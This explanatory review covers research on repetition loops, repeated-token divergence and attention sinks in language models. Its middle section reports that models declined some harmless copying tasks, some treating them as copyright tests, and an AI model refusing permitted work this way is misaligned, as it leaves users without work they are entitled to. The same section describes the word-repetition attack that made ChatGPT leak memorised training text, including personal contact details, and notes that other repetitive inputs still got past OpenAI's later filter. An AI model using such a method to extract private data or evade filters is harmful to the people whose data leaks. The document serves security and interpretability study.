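Researchers can also look for a repetition direction without an autoencoder, by comparing activations from repetitive and non-repetitive outputs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for a different kind of text generator, the continuous diffusion model, in *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models*. Such a model starts with random vectors for all positions in a text and removes the noise in many small steps. The models they studied, called ELF, choose the tokens only at the end. They use self-conditioning, which means that at each step the model predicts the finished text's vectors and feeds this prediction into the next step.

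Repetition increased as the researchers strengthened this feedback, and a model trained without it produced almost no repetition. To find the direction, they generated 4,096 samples and ranked them by the share of four-word sequences that had already occurred in the same text. They averaged the feedback vectors of the most repetitive quarter, subtracted the average of the least repetitive quarter, and scaled the result to length 1. During generation, they subtracted half of this vector from the feedback at every step.

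In the smallest ELF model, this cut the average share of repeated four-word sequences from 7.28% to 4.48%, with almost no change in a grammar score. The same direction also reduced repetition in two larger ELF models. However, 74% of the smallest model's outputs were still more repetitive than 95% of BBC news articles, down from 90% of outputs before the change.

The researchers propose that the feedback pulls the predictions towards a repetitive state, mainly along one direction. Their mathematical argument holds only near that state and relies on simplifying assumptions, and the direction they subtracted only partly matches the dominant one they measured. The result also doesn't show whether autoregressive models have a single repetition direction, because in those models repeated tokens enter the context and influence later tokens, while in ELF the feedback passes between versions of the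 whole text before any token exists.

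## Do all loops come from the same mechanism?

Edits to neurons and features often stopped some loops but not others, and in Gemma 4 the neurons that mattered most changed from one looping run to the next. This may be because loops that look the same come from different processes inside the model. Mahaut and Franzon tested this idea by comparing spontaneous loops with prompted ones. Spontaneous loops, like the crater loop, start without any repetition in the prompt, while prompted loops start because the prompt already contains copies of a phrase, as in the pasted-copy experiments of Xu and colleagues.

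### The same cycle with and without a lead-in

Mahaut and Franzon worked mainly with Pythia-1.4B, an open model. They truncated 16,000 human-written sentences from the Pile, a large collection of English text, and let the model continue each one with greedy decoding. About 82% of the sentences led to a loop, with cycles averaging around 25 tokens. For each loop, they wrote a second prompt that contained the same cycle twice, and all of these prompts led to loops too. Because the repeated text was the same in both conditions, they could look for differences in how the model produced it.

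A transformer has no record of who wrote its context, which complicates the comparison between spontaneous and prompted loops. If the original sentence is followed by two copies, the model computes the same thing whether it wrote the copies or someone pasted them in. With equal numbers of copies, the two conditions can therefore differ only in the text before the copies, which includes a human sentence only in spontaneous loops. A useful control would put an unrelated sentence before the pasted copies. If prompted loops then looked like spontaneous ones inside the model, the difference would come from having other text to attend to, and a second mechanism would be unnecessary.

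In the spontaneous loops, the model gave the cycle's tokens high probabilities from the early cycles on, whereas in the prompted loops the probabilities began low and rose sharply around the second cycle. By the later cycles, the model was highly certain in both conditions. Entropy showed the same pattern in reverse.

The early gap comes mostly from the experimental design. Greedy decoding produced the spontaneous cycles, so every token in them was the model's top choice when it first appeared. The first copy in a prompted loop opens the text, so the model has no earlier context to predict it from, and its probability would be low under any theory of repetition. The later convergence is more informative. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that the processes in the two conditions may become more similar as the cycles accumulate.

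### Which heads support the cycle

The comparison of attention heads bears more directly on mechanism. Mahaut and Franzon used a contrast measure to test whether a head's output favours the token that continues the cycle or works against it. They calculated this with the tuned lens, a mapping trained for each layer to turn the residual stream into an approximation of the model's final prediction. The model's own final matrix is a poor guide to what heads in early layers favour, because later layers still transform their output.

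Two heads supported the cycle in both conditions. The spontaneous loops also drew on many other heads across the network, which were active from early on, while the prompted loops drew on only a few others. Some heads worked against the cycle, but only in the prompted loops, and their effect grew as the loop continued. Mahaut and Franzon leave the role of these heads open. They may be copy-suppressing heads, like L10H7 in GPT-2 Small, but a spontaneous loop also fills the context with copies, so copy suppression alone would not explain why no heads worked against the cycle in the spontaneous loops.

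The trained mapping weakens this evidence somewhat. It was trained on whole stream vectors, but one head's output is only a small part of such a vector. It can also learn associations that the model doesn't use. If a vector usually accompanies "Download" in ordinary text, the mapping may score "Download" highly even when later layers ignore that vector. A high contrast therefore suggests that a head may contribute to the loop. Showing that the loop needs the head would require an ablation, which none of the three comparisons (probabilities, heads and sampling) includes.

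The pattern is also less clear in other sizes of Pythia. The 70-million-parameter model relied heavily on the same two heads in both conditions, so Mahaut and Franzon suggest that small models may use more similar mechanisms for the two kinds of loop. The 6.9-billion model showed hints of the contrast seen in the 1.4-billion model, but they ran it at reduced numerical precision and warn that its results are harder to interpret. The evidence for different heads therefore comes mostly from the 1.4-billion model.

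### How the loops respond to random sampling

If a loop depends on a specific copying process, random sampling might change its content less. Mahaut and Franzon replaced greedy decoding with top-p sampling and compared the new cycles with the greedy ones using ROUGE-L, an overlap score that is 1 for identical text. With few copies in the prompt and p below 0.5, nearly all continuations still looped in both conditions, but often on different text. The overlap fell below 0.5 in both conditions and below 0.25 in the spontaneous one.

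When the prompt contained more copies, prompted loops stayed close to the greedy cycle even at high values of p, while the content of spontaneous loops continued to vary. In one example that began with the line "Justice League Doom Movie 720p HD Free Download", greedy decoding produced a loop of a similar line about *Mortal Kombat*. At p = 0.2 the model looped on the *Justice League* line instead, and at p = 1 it did not loop. When the prompt already contained the *Mortal Kombat* line, the model repeated that line at p = 0.2, 0.6 and 1.

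At p = 0.2, top-p sampling can differ from greedy decoding only where the most likely token has a probability below 0.2. In this example, the greedy continuation opened with "Mortal" and the sampled one with "The", so the most likely first token had a probability below 0.2. The model may have assigned a high probability to some download title coming next, but no single title was highly likely. Sampling could therefore change the phrase before any loop existed, and the model then repeated the new phrase.

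This explains why spontaneous loops varied more when sampling began at the end of a human sentence, but not fully why they still varied after the prompt contained several copies. The human sentence may again be the cause, because it gives the model other words to reuse.

### A changed interpretation

Mahaut and Franzon explained their results differently in the first and latest versions of their paper. In the first, they suggested that spontaneous loops use broad information from the context, through many attention heads. They described prompted loops as the result of a simple copying procedure that the model uses by default when it has few other cues. They left for future work the question of how either behaviour develops during training.

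The abstract of the latest version reports that the heads behind prompted loops specialise gradually during training, while spontaneous loops appear early and have no defined circuit. It also reports that attention in spontaneous loops falls disproportionately on tokens that carry little information, and suggests that these loops are a fallback for when the model can't retrieve relevant context. Previously, the paper applied the idea of a default to prompted loops rather than spontaneous ones.

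The observations in the two versions could all be correct. But the same contrast between many heads and few has been used to support nearly opposite accounts of which loop is the fallback, so it can't be strong evidence for either. The result on low-information tokens also needs a baseline. The first token of a text attracts heavy attention anyway, so a useful comparison would be whether low-information tokens receive more attention in a spontaneous loop than in ordinary writing by the same model. Failing to find a circuit also doesn't show that none exists.

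### Repetition as what a model does when it runs out of answers

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) had already proposed that repetition is one of three failures that models fall back on under epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge. The other two are degenerate text, which rephrases earlier statements or follows a fixed template, and hallucination, in which the model states false facts.

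The researchers created this uncertainty deliberately. Their main test has 95 questions about well-known topics, each with at most 15 correct answers, and the prompt asks for 25. When asked to list 25 planets in the solar system, one model gave the eight planets, then Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno, and filled the remaining places by repeating Ceres and the asteroids in varying order. After item 25 it started the list again and kept repeating it indefinitely. The researchers labelled each item as correct, hallucinated or repeated. They ran the test with greedy decoding on Pythia, OLMo and Llama models, and added questions about invented people, as well as biographies of famous and obscure people.

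Larger models repeated less and hallucinated more. On questions about invented people, the share of hallucinated answers rose from about 15% in Pythia models with under a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones. Longer training had a similar effect. Pythia-6.9B mostly repeated itself after 2 to 4 billion tokens, and later produced more correct and more false answers. Raising the sampling temperature also replaced some repetitions with hallucinations. The trend remained when Ivgi and colleagues stopped asking for a specific number of answers. From smaller to larger Pythia models, repetitions fell from 16.4 to 9.7 and hallucinations rose from 2.9 to 6.2.

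Some of this trade-off follows from the length of the list. If a list has 25 places and at most 15 correct answers, at least ten places are left over, and a model that fills them without repeating earlier items has to invent new ones. The results are convincing evidence that stronger models fill those places differently, but less convincing evidence that uncertainty made the weaker models repeat.

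The order within a single answer has a similar problem. Models usually gave correct items first, then false ones, then repeats. To test this, the researchers numbered the labels (repetition 1, hallucination 2, correct 3) and computed

ShiftScore = (1/(n − 1)) × the number of positions i with f(i + 1) ≥ f(i)

where f(i) is the label of item i and n is the number of items. They compared the scores with those expected from a random order and found p-values below 10⁻⁸ for every model and dataset. As printed, however, the formula gives a perfect score to the reverse order, from repeats to correct answers. The expected order also scores well, because most neighbouring labels in it are equal. A high score therefore shows that equal labels cluster together, without showing which cluster comes first. The inequality may simply be a misprint. A random order is a poor baseline in any case, since a repeat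 can never come before the item it repeats.

The plots of individual answers support the order that Ivgi and colleagues describe, and the planets example shows why it is plausible. But the theory fits lists of facts better than the sentences that Mahaut and Franzon used. A half-finished sentence usually has many good continuations, so a model can be unsure what comes next without lacking knowledge. Ivgi and colleagues distinguish this kind of uncertainty from epistemic uncertainty and leave the former to future work. It may matter more than epistemic uncertainty for the 82% of sentences that ended in loops.

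### Can a model be uncertain and confident at once?

Uncertainty can lead a model into a loop, even though the model gives the next token a probability close to 1 once it is looping. Pipis and colleagues found that the probabilities still looked fairly normal at the start of a loop. Duan and colleagues compared 50 looping and 50 non-looping outputs from reasoning models and found that words such as "But" and "Wait", which tend to occur where a model is least sure how to continue, were most frequent just before the repetition began. Entropy dropped towards zero after that.

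A model can be confident about the next word while being uncertain about the facts. After "Pallas" in a list of planets that has continued into asteroids, a model could be almost certain that the next word is "Vesta" and still have no information about a fourteenth planet. Its probabilities describe how the text will continue, and the text becomes easy to predict after enough asteroids.

The high early probabilities that Mahaut and Franzon report for spontaneous loops therefore don't refute the fallback theory, because the average can be high even if the first word was uncertain, as in the *Justice League* example. Ivgi and colleagues add that a model's uncertainty may not show in its logits once it has settled on a fallback. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, because low confidence would count as uncertainty and high confidence as a sign that the fallback has already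 started.

A better test would change the information available to the model while keeping the form of the task the same. Researchers could find a list question on which a model begins to repeat after six correct answers, add the missing answers in a paragraph before the question, and run the model again. If it then completed the list and stopped, missing information would be a likely cause of the original loop. If it still repeated after six items, that would be evidence against the theory.

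### Separating two mechanisms from two ways in

Spontaneous and prompted loops could start for different reasons and then depend on the same process. In the reasoning models that Duan and colleagues studied, loops of repeated sentences tended to follow failed attempts at self-correction, while loops of repeated digits tended to arise in long calculations. Once either kind of loop had started, the models attended mainly to the beginning of the text and the most recent tokens. This observation doesn't prove that one process sustains both, but it does show that different triggers are weak evidence for different mechanisms.

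Ablation could provide stronger evidence. If switching off one group of attention heads stopped 80% of prompted loops but only 10% of spontaneous ones, both kinds might still share a mechanism, because prompted loops might just be easier to disrupt. The case for two mechanisms would be much better if switching off a second group had the opposite effect, stopping most spontaneous loops and few prompted ones, and if random disturbances of the same size had neither effect.

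If there are two ways into one mechanism, the groups should have different effects before the first repeat but similar effects after ten cycles. If there are two separate mechanisms, the effects should still differ after ten cycles. Both conditions would need the same cycles, the same number of copies and the same amount of preceding text, so that the test doesn't again confuse differences in context with differences in mechanism.

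A head that appears unimportant in this test may still matter, because later heads can compensate for its loss, as they did in GPT-2 Small. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda found such compensation in several model families. It varied a lot between prompts and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. If later layers compensate more in text that opens with a human sentence, switching off the same head would affect spontaneous loops less, even if both kinds of loop depended on it equally. To check for this, researchers would have to measure how the later layers respond or switch off whole groups of heads at once.

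Testing only induction heads would also be a mistake. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* notes that induction heads work alongside other components, some of which matter more for various in-context tasks. Induction heads may well be the main mechanism in prompted loops, which are about the simplest such task. But if ablating them stopped the prompted loops but not the spontaneous ones, the spontaneous loops could still be copying earlier text through other heads.

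## What happens when a model is told to repeat one word forever?

A model told to repeat one word forever can stop on its own, unlike a model stuck in the loops described so far. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) to keep repeating a single word. It wrote the word several hundred times and then moved on to unrelated text. This text was often nonsense, but a small part of it was copied word for word from documents in the model's training data.

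This drift is known as repeated-token divergence. A later version of the work, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando et al., 2025), defines it as a model first carrying out a repetitive task correctly, then departing from it and continuing to write. A model that refuses, or that stops after 50 copies, has not diverged.

### How much of the text was memorised

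Nasr and colleagues spent $200 on queries and extracted over 10,000 different passages of memorised text. The count is 27,171 in the results of the 2025 version, but still "more than 10,000" in its introduction. The passages included program code, whole poems such as "The Raven", and an email signature with a real person's contact details. The longest, a website's terms of service, was over 4,000 characters long.

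OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's training data, so the researchers could not search it for the passages. They combined four public training datasets into a 9-terabyte corpus and counted a passage as memorised if at least 50 tokens in a row, about 38 words, appeared there verbatim. To choose this threshold, they checked how much text recent news articles shared with older training data by coincidence. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

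The test misses a lot of copied text because the corpus is only a stand-in for the real training data. The researchers searched the web by hand for 494 of the outputs and found 150, while the corpus contained only 70.

A second experiment makes it very likely that OpenAI trained on the matching text, which a match alone doesn't prove. The researchers took the 1,000 longest passages and gave gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model without the chat format, all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed 75% of them exactly. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% when prompted the same way, although it had produced all of these passages after drifting. The training that turned the model into a chat assistant apparently hid the memorised text without erasing it.

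Even so, most of the text ChatGPT produced after it drifted away from repeating the word was not detectably copied from its training data. Roughly 3% of the tokens in that text belonged to a memorised passage, about 150 times the rate of about 0.02% under ordinary prompting.

### The choice of word

The amount of memorised text the model produced depended heavily on the repeated word. Repeating "company" produced over 164 times as much as repeating "know". Some words made the model drift from the repetition less often, and some led to less memorised text even when it did drift.

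The repeated word could also influence the subject of the text that followed. Repeating "book" or "poem" sometimes led to passages from novels or complete poems, and repeating an obscene word tended to produce explicit material. The model therefore sometimes retained information about the word when it stopped repeating it.

In these tests, ChatGPT drifted only when the word was a single token. When the word had several tokens, the model either kept repeating it or replied that repeating it would not be productive.

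### OpenAI's response and later models

The researchers discovered the behaviour in July 2023, reported it to OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. Meanwhile, other people noticed the drift independently, without realising that some of the text came from training data.

In response, OpenAI had begun filtering prompts with long runs of a single token by November 2023, according to *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024), a report from the file-storage company Dropbox. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’* reports that ChatGPT also began to flag requests for endless repetition as violations of its terms of service. Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation* quotes a more tentative warning and notes that the terms did not explicitly forbid such requests.

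Breitenbach and Wood found that other repetitive inputs could still make GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 diverge, and OpenAI widened the filter on 29 January 2024. Such a filter blocks certain prompts but does not change how the model responds to repetition. Nasr and colleagues likewise write that OpenAI has patched their attack, but that the general problem of divergence remains.

They also tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, which diverged in 44% of 3,750 outputs. Only 0.35% of the tokens in its divergent outputs came from memorised passages, which the researchers traced to 23 documents.

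The closest published test of 2025 models is *Context Rot* (2025), a study of long inputs by Chroma, a company that makes retrieval software for AI applications. The models had to copy a text that repeated one word between 25 and 10,000 times, with a single different word somewhere in it. This task differs from endless repetition because the prompt already contains the whole run and the correct answer has a definite end.

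Several models drifted from the text they were told to repeat. Gemini 2.5 Pro began adding words that were not in the input at around 500 to 750 words. In one case it copied "orange" three times and then produced what looks like part of the web address of a news story about a sheriff in Orange County, California. Chroma did not check whether the address came from training data. GPT-4.1 nano switched from "San Francisco" to "san Francisco" and then repeated the misspelling.

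Other models failed in other ways. Claude Opus 4 declined 2.89% of the tasks, in some cases treating them as a possible test of whether it would reproduce copyrighted text. GPT-4.1 declined 2.55%. Many models repeated the word too many times, continuing until they reached the output limit, which is an ordinary loop. GPT-3.5 Turbo returned nothing on 60.29% of the tasks because of a content filter, quite possibly the one OpenAI introduced after the original discovery.

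None of these figures measures the rate of drift when a model is asked to repeat a word forever. A brief search found no such measurement for the leading models of 2025, and no test of any kind for models released in 2026. It is therefore unclear whether current models still drift. A refusal by a commercial chatbot would not settle the question, because a filter could be responsible.

### Drift in open models

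Researchers can study open models without a company's filter in between. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 of them, including versions of LLaMA, Pythia and Mistral, and found that all diverged, but at very different rates. The models almost never drifted into memorised text, doing so in less than 0.05% of cases for two Pythia models and less than 0.14% for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA.

These models had still memorised plenty of text. When the researchers prompted the larger of the two Pythia models with random snippets of Wikipedia, 0.548% of its output tokens belonged to memorised passages. Drifting is therefore not an especially good way to extract memorised text in general. It probably worked on ChatGPT because chat training had blocked the easier methods. Nasr and colleagues also speculate that OpenAI trained the model on the same data many times.

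*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples in which LLaMA-1 drifts away from the original word but still ends up in a new loop. In one, the model moves from "poem" to "poetry" and "rhymes", then keeps repeating "rhyming". In the other, it switches from "poem" to a passage about the United States in the nineteenth century and soon gets stuck on two sentences about social change and industrialisation.

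The same paper gives an example of leaked training data from Pythia-12B. After 50 copies of "as", Pythia-12B's output explained that 3D printing begins with a digital model, which software slices into thin layers. Yona and colleagues found a web page in the training data that describes the same steps, and they call the output a rephrasing of it.

A paraphrase like this is weak evidence of memorisation. The longest run of words the two texts share is "model is then sliced into". That is five words, and the 50-token test requires about 38. Almost any introduction to 3D printing describes these steps in this order, so a model that had learned the subject from many pages could write the passage without having memorised any one of them. A similar page is also easy to find when one searches hundreds of gigabytes of text for a match to the output.

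The 50-token test has the opposite weakness, since it would reject a memorised passage if the model had changed every tenth word. Researchers could test whether drifting text is unusually close to the training data by comparing it with ordinary Pythia output on the same subjects. If both matched the training data equally closely, the resemblance would not be specific to drifting text.

### Text that reads as distress

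Some of the text that models produce when they drift from the repeated word sounds like a complaint. While copying a run of 5,000 words, nearly all of them "golden", Qwen3-8B wrote "I'm not in the mood. I need to chill out." It added that it might go to the beach, then repeated the same few sentences until the end of the output Chroma published.

There is little reason to read this text as a report of how the task affected the model. Part of it cannot accurately describe the model, because a language model cannot go to the beach. A person who had typed "golden" thousands of times might well write something similar, and a model trained to continue human text could produce it for that reason alone. The insistent tone comes largely from the loop, which would make any sentence sound urgent.

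Chroma also doesn't report how often such text appeared. Its other printed outputs include strings of dashes and the broken web address, which nobody would take for self-description, but readers are more likely to remember the one that sounds human. It would be useful to compare how often first-person complaints follow a long run of one word with how often they follow other inputs that disrupt the model equally. Even a large difference would show only that repetition makes this kind of text more likely. Neither that result nor the absence of such text would settle whether the model has any experience.

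### Why the drift is puzzling

Xu and colleagues found in experiments that each copy of a sentence made the next more probable. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on models that read text from images, describes the same feedback for single tokens. If this is right, a model that has written "poem" 300 times should be less likely than ever to write anything else.

ChatGPT eventually stopped, but that does not by itself contradict this. If a model samples its tokens at random and repeats the word with a constant probability of 0.99, it has about an 8% chance of writing 250 more copies in a row (0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08). A long run would usually end by chance, even if the earlier copies still made the word as likely as before.

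Probabilities from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, used because ChatGPT's were not available, show that the repetition does not end purely by chance. After about 250 repetitions of a single-token word, Nasr and colleagues saw the probability of another copy fall rapidly from 90% to below 0.1%, a drop of about 9 in logits. For words of two or three tokens, the probability stayed above 99% even after several thousand repetitions.

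The fall doesn't conflict with the earlier measurements, because Wang used at most 30 copies of a noun, and Xu and colleagues stopped at 100 copies of a sentence. Repeating a single word could make it more likely to continue at first and less likely later.

The longer words make the fall hard to explain. A two-token word repeated 1,000 times takes up 2,000 tokens, eight times as many as 250 copies of a single-token word, so the drift cannot be due simply to the number of copies or the length of the text. The model also cannot just be predicting that such a long run must end soon, since this would apply to longer words too. The obvious remaining difference is that in a run of a single-token word, every token is identical to the one before it. Yona and colleagues argue that this leads the model to treat the repeated tokens like the first token of a text.

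These probabilities come from only one model, so the contrast may be less sharp in others. The curves are also medians over 40 words. Yona and colleagues found that for some single tokens in LLaMA-2, no number of repetitions they tested caused the internal disturbance they hold responsible.

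## Why does a long run of one word disturb the model?

In a transformer, later tokens attend heavily to the first token of a text, whatever it is. Researchers call a position like this an attention sink. Yona and colleagues trace repeated-token divergence to the way these sinks form. They argue that once a text contains enough copies of one word, the parts of the model that turn the first token into a sink also respond to the copies.

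### What a sink is

In LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often receives more attention than any other token in 98% of the attention heads, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026). That token usually carries little information. In many models it is a special start token that is the same for every input.

Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues named the attention sink in 2023 while looking for an efficient way to generate very long texts. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes their findings. A program can save memory by discarding the keys and values of the oldest tokens, but perplexity rose by orders of magnitude when this removed the first few tokens. Keeping just four of them brought it back down. The speech model Moshi may have had the same problem, since it repeated itself far less when Kim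 and colleagues made it keep the first entry in its memory.

Mingjie Sun and colleagues later connected sinks to massive activations, a few entries in the stream vector that are thousands of times larger than the rest. Because of these entries, the rescaling before each attention layer makes the rest of the vector very small. Suppose a vector of 4,096 numbers has one entry of 1,000 and the others are about 1. Rescaling divides everything by about 15.7, so the large entry becomes about 64 and the others shrink to about 0.06. So little remains of the original word that the resulting key is nearly the same whatever the first token was.

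In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) measured the consequences in Llama 3 8B. The first token's key vector is shorter than average, but it still gets high attention scores because it points in nearly the same direction as most queries. Its value vector is also short, so a head that attends mainly to the first token adds very little to the residual stream.

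### Why models form sinks

When a word has not occurred before, an induction head at that word has nothing to copy, but its attention must still go somewhere because the weights add up to one. A token with a very short value vector is a good place for it because that token adds little to the head's output.

Gu and colleagues tested this explanation by training small models, with about 60 million parameters not counting the word vectors, on 5 billion tokens. Their sink score is the share of heads whose average attention to a position exceeds 0.3. In an ordinary model, the first token's score was 18%. They then gave every head one extra learned key whose value was fixed at zero. The extra key's score was 73%, the first token's fell to zero, and the model predicted text equally well. In another model, they replaced softmax with a function that computes each weight separately, so the weights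 need not add up to one. The score dropped to 0.4% and the massive activations disappeared. With a billion parameters, the same change reduced the score from 45% to 2.5%, but the loss was slightly higher (3.10 instead of 3.07).

These results are strong because they come from changing how models are built and trained. They suggest that a model needs some way for an attention head to do nothing, and that the first token serves this purpose when the design offers no other way.

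Two other accounts are compatible with this one. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) reports a proposal that sinks keep the vectors of different tokens from mixing too much, as one would expect if heads often do nothing. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that sinks follow from a single layer where the first token's vector suddenly grows, and concludes that they are not an artefact of softmax. But that finding is about where sinks arise inside a trained model, while the softmax experiments are about why training produces them.

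Some recent models have a built-in substitute for the first token as an attention sink. OpenAI's GPT-OSS, for example, adds learned terms to the softmax that work like virtual sink tokens. But the first token can still receive substantial attention, as *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports for DeepSeek-V4, a 2026 model with a similar mechanism.

### How copies come to look like a first token

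LLaMA-2, the model that Yona and colleagues examined most closely, has no direct signal marking the first position. It uses rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The attention scores then reflect the distance between two tokens, but the residual stream contains no position number, so the model has to identify the first token in some other way.

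The model distinguishes the first token from later ones in the first attention layer. In that layer's heads, a token's query is nearly at right angles to its own key, so a token tends to attend to tokens other than itself. But a model that writes from left to right lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token's attention all goes to itself. The head's output for the first token is therefore built from that token's value alone, while every later token gets a mixture of values. After this layer, the vectors of first tokens and later tokens lie in separate regions, and Yona and colleagues found a single neuron that distinguishes them perfectly.

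In the second layer, a few "sink neurons" respond to this mark by adding a very long vector to the stream at the first token. This produces the massive activation, which attracts attention in later layers.

Suppose the text is "poem" a thousand times. The last "poem" attends to other tokens, but nearly all of them are also "poem". In the first layer, a token's value depends only on which token it is, so all the copies have the same value, and the average of identical vectors is that same vector. The output for the last "poem" is therefore almost the same as if it had attended only to itself. The sink neurons respond, the vector grows, and later layers give the copies the kind of attention they normally give the first token.

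Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, describe a similar two-layer circuit and add a simple model of what the neurons can detect. Suppose every value has length 1, shares a component of size α with all the others, and otherwise points in a random direction. If a head spreads its attention with weights p₁, p₂ and so on, the average squared length of its output is

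α² + (1 − α²) × Σᵢ pᵢ²

For the first token, the only weight is 1, so the result is 1. With 64 equal weights and α = 0.5, it is about 0.26, because the random parts mostly cancel. In Llama-3.1-8B, the measured length of the first layer's attention output falls from 0.87 at the first token to 0.59 after 64 more. In a run of identical tokens, the values all point the same way, so nothing cancels and the length stays at 1 however the head spreads its attention.

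### The neurons, and what happens without them

To find sink neurons, Yona and colleagues picked the neurons that add the longest vectors at the start marker, then ablated them to check. They also recorded how many copies of a token it took to produce a sink.

| Model | Copies needed | Layer, counting from 0 | Sink neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 7B | 450 | 2 | 7003 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 1,000 | 1 | 7890, 10411 |
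| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | 1 | 198, 2427 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 1,200 | 1 | 7310, 8572 |

Setting the sink neurons to zero greatly shortened the stream vectors at both the first token and the repeated ones. This is good evidence that the same neurons enlarge the vectors in both places. However, the result concerns only vector length and does not show what the model writes next.

The team's patch for LLaMA-2 comes closer to testing that. Zeroing a sink neuron everywhere would also remove the normal sink at the first token, so the patch does not change the neuron there. It copies the neuron's activation at the second token, where there is normally no sink, to all later positions in the prompt, and holds the neuron at that value while the model generates text.

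Yona and colleagues report that the patch prevents the drift, but they support this with sample outputs rather than a success rate. Measuring that rate over many words and models would make the causal claim much more convincing.

The researchers measured the patch's side effects on five standard benchmarks. LLaMA-2's scores changed by between −0.18 and +0.97 points. LLaMA-1 lost 1.83 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and its other scores changed by less than 0.3. Mistral lost between 0.48 and 1.11 points on all five. The researchers call these changes negligible. That is fair for the LLaMA models on the whole, but Mistral's consistent losses look more like a small but real decline. They report no benchmark results for a patched Llama 3.

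### Why the earlier text stops mattering

A request to repeat "poem" starts with an instruction, so the copies always have other text before them. They still come to look like a first token because the instruction's share of the attention shrinks as the run grows.

If a run of n copies of one token follows k prefix tokens and all attention scores are equal, the prefix receives k/(k + n) of the attention. With ten prefix tokens, this is 50% after 10 copies, 9% after 100 and about 1% after 1,000.

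Real scores are unequal, but they are bounded, because the vocabulary is finite and the model's weights are fixed. If no prefix token's score exceeds any copy's score by more than Δ, then

prefix share ≤ k e^Δ / (k e^Δ + n)

The numerator stays the same while n grows, so the share still falls towards zero, but it can fall very slowly. With ten prefix tokens and a lead of Δ = 4, the share can still be 35% after 1,000 copies, and it may take about 54,000 copies to reach 1%. Heads that attend more to tokens other than the current one would give the prefix such a lead. This may partly explain why the models in the table needed hundreds or thousands of copies.

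The rest of the argument is short. Write v for the value of the repeated token, vⱼ for the value of prefix token j, wⱼ for its attention weight and W for the prefix's total share. The head's output at the last copy is

Σⱼ wⱼ vⱼ + (1 − W) v

Subtracting v from the last copy's output leaves Σⱼ wⱼ (vⱼ − v). If no value is longer than r, the length of this difference is at most 2rW, which goes to zero along with W. The output therefore approaches v, which is what the same token would output on its own. Yona and colleagues extend the proof through all the layers. As the run grows, the model's final vector approaches the one it produces for a text containing only that token, without even a start marker.

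A limit doesn't show how soon the effect becomes noticeable, so the researchers tested it in LLaMA-2. They put a short prefix before up to 500 copies of "cat", "dog", "the" or "bla" and compared the first attention layer's output with its output for the word alone. The two outputs clearly converged within 500 copies.

Federico Barbero, one of the team, had earlier proved a related result with Banino and other colleagues in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024). They compared a sequence with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token. If information about position fades with distance, the model's final vectors for the two become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows. Computers store these vectors with limited precision, so at some length rounding erases the difference. In Gemma 7B, the vectors for two runs of ones, one a digit longer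 than the other, were nearly close enough for this to happen at about 50 digits. Adding a comma after every third digit kept them well apart.

A model in this state cannot count how many copies it has written. Losing count is not enough to cause drift, since the model could keep repeating the word. Yona and colleagues add that drift also requires the long run to resemble the beginning of a text.

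Barbero and colleagues also asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a long row of ones that ended in a zero. It started to answer "one" when the row reached about 300 digits. A hint that the answer was not necessarily a one helped considerably, so at these lengths the information about the zero was hard to retrieve but not completely lost.

### Does position encoding create the sink?

Yona and colleagues partly attribute the disturbance to RoPE, because it makes it hard for a model to distinguish the first token from later copies. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested whether RoPE makes the first token a sink. They removed the start marker and gave the first token's key the rotation of a random later position. If the sink depended on that rotation, it should have weakened sharply. In Llama-2-7B the sink score fell only from 93.1% to 92.7%, and it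 did not fall substantially in any of the five models.

They then made the 16th token of ordinary text attend only to itself, as the first token must. This turned the 16th token into a sink to some degree in all five models. Applying the change in just three early layers produced at least 90% of the effect, while applying it in middle or late layers had almost no effect.

They suggest that the key condition is that the head's output contains only one value, unmixed with others. They tested this with runs of a single token, where the output is unmixed even when attention is spread over many positions. The sequences had 64 tokens and no start marker, and the tokens were either all identical or included one different token in the first, second or third place.

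| Model | Sink score of 16th token, normally | When it attends only to itself | Score of first token, all 64 identical | One token different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.7% | 84% | 0% | 68–80% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.1% | 74% | 0% | 69–80% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0% | 51% | 0% | 42–55% |
| Pythia-1B | 0% | 47% | 0% | under 1% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 4% | 15% | 0% | 7–16% |

The zeros for identical tokens are consistent with the idea that repeated tokens become sinks. In Llama-3.2-3B, massive activations appeared at every position of the uniform run. When every token looks like the first, attention is split among them, and none gets more than 0.3 on average. Gu and colleagues had already found the same zeros in LLaMA and Mistral models and explained them this way. A single different token ended the effect for the tokens after it, whose outputs were now mixtures.

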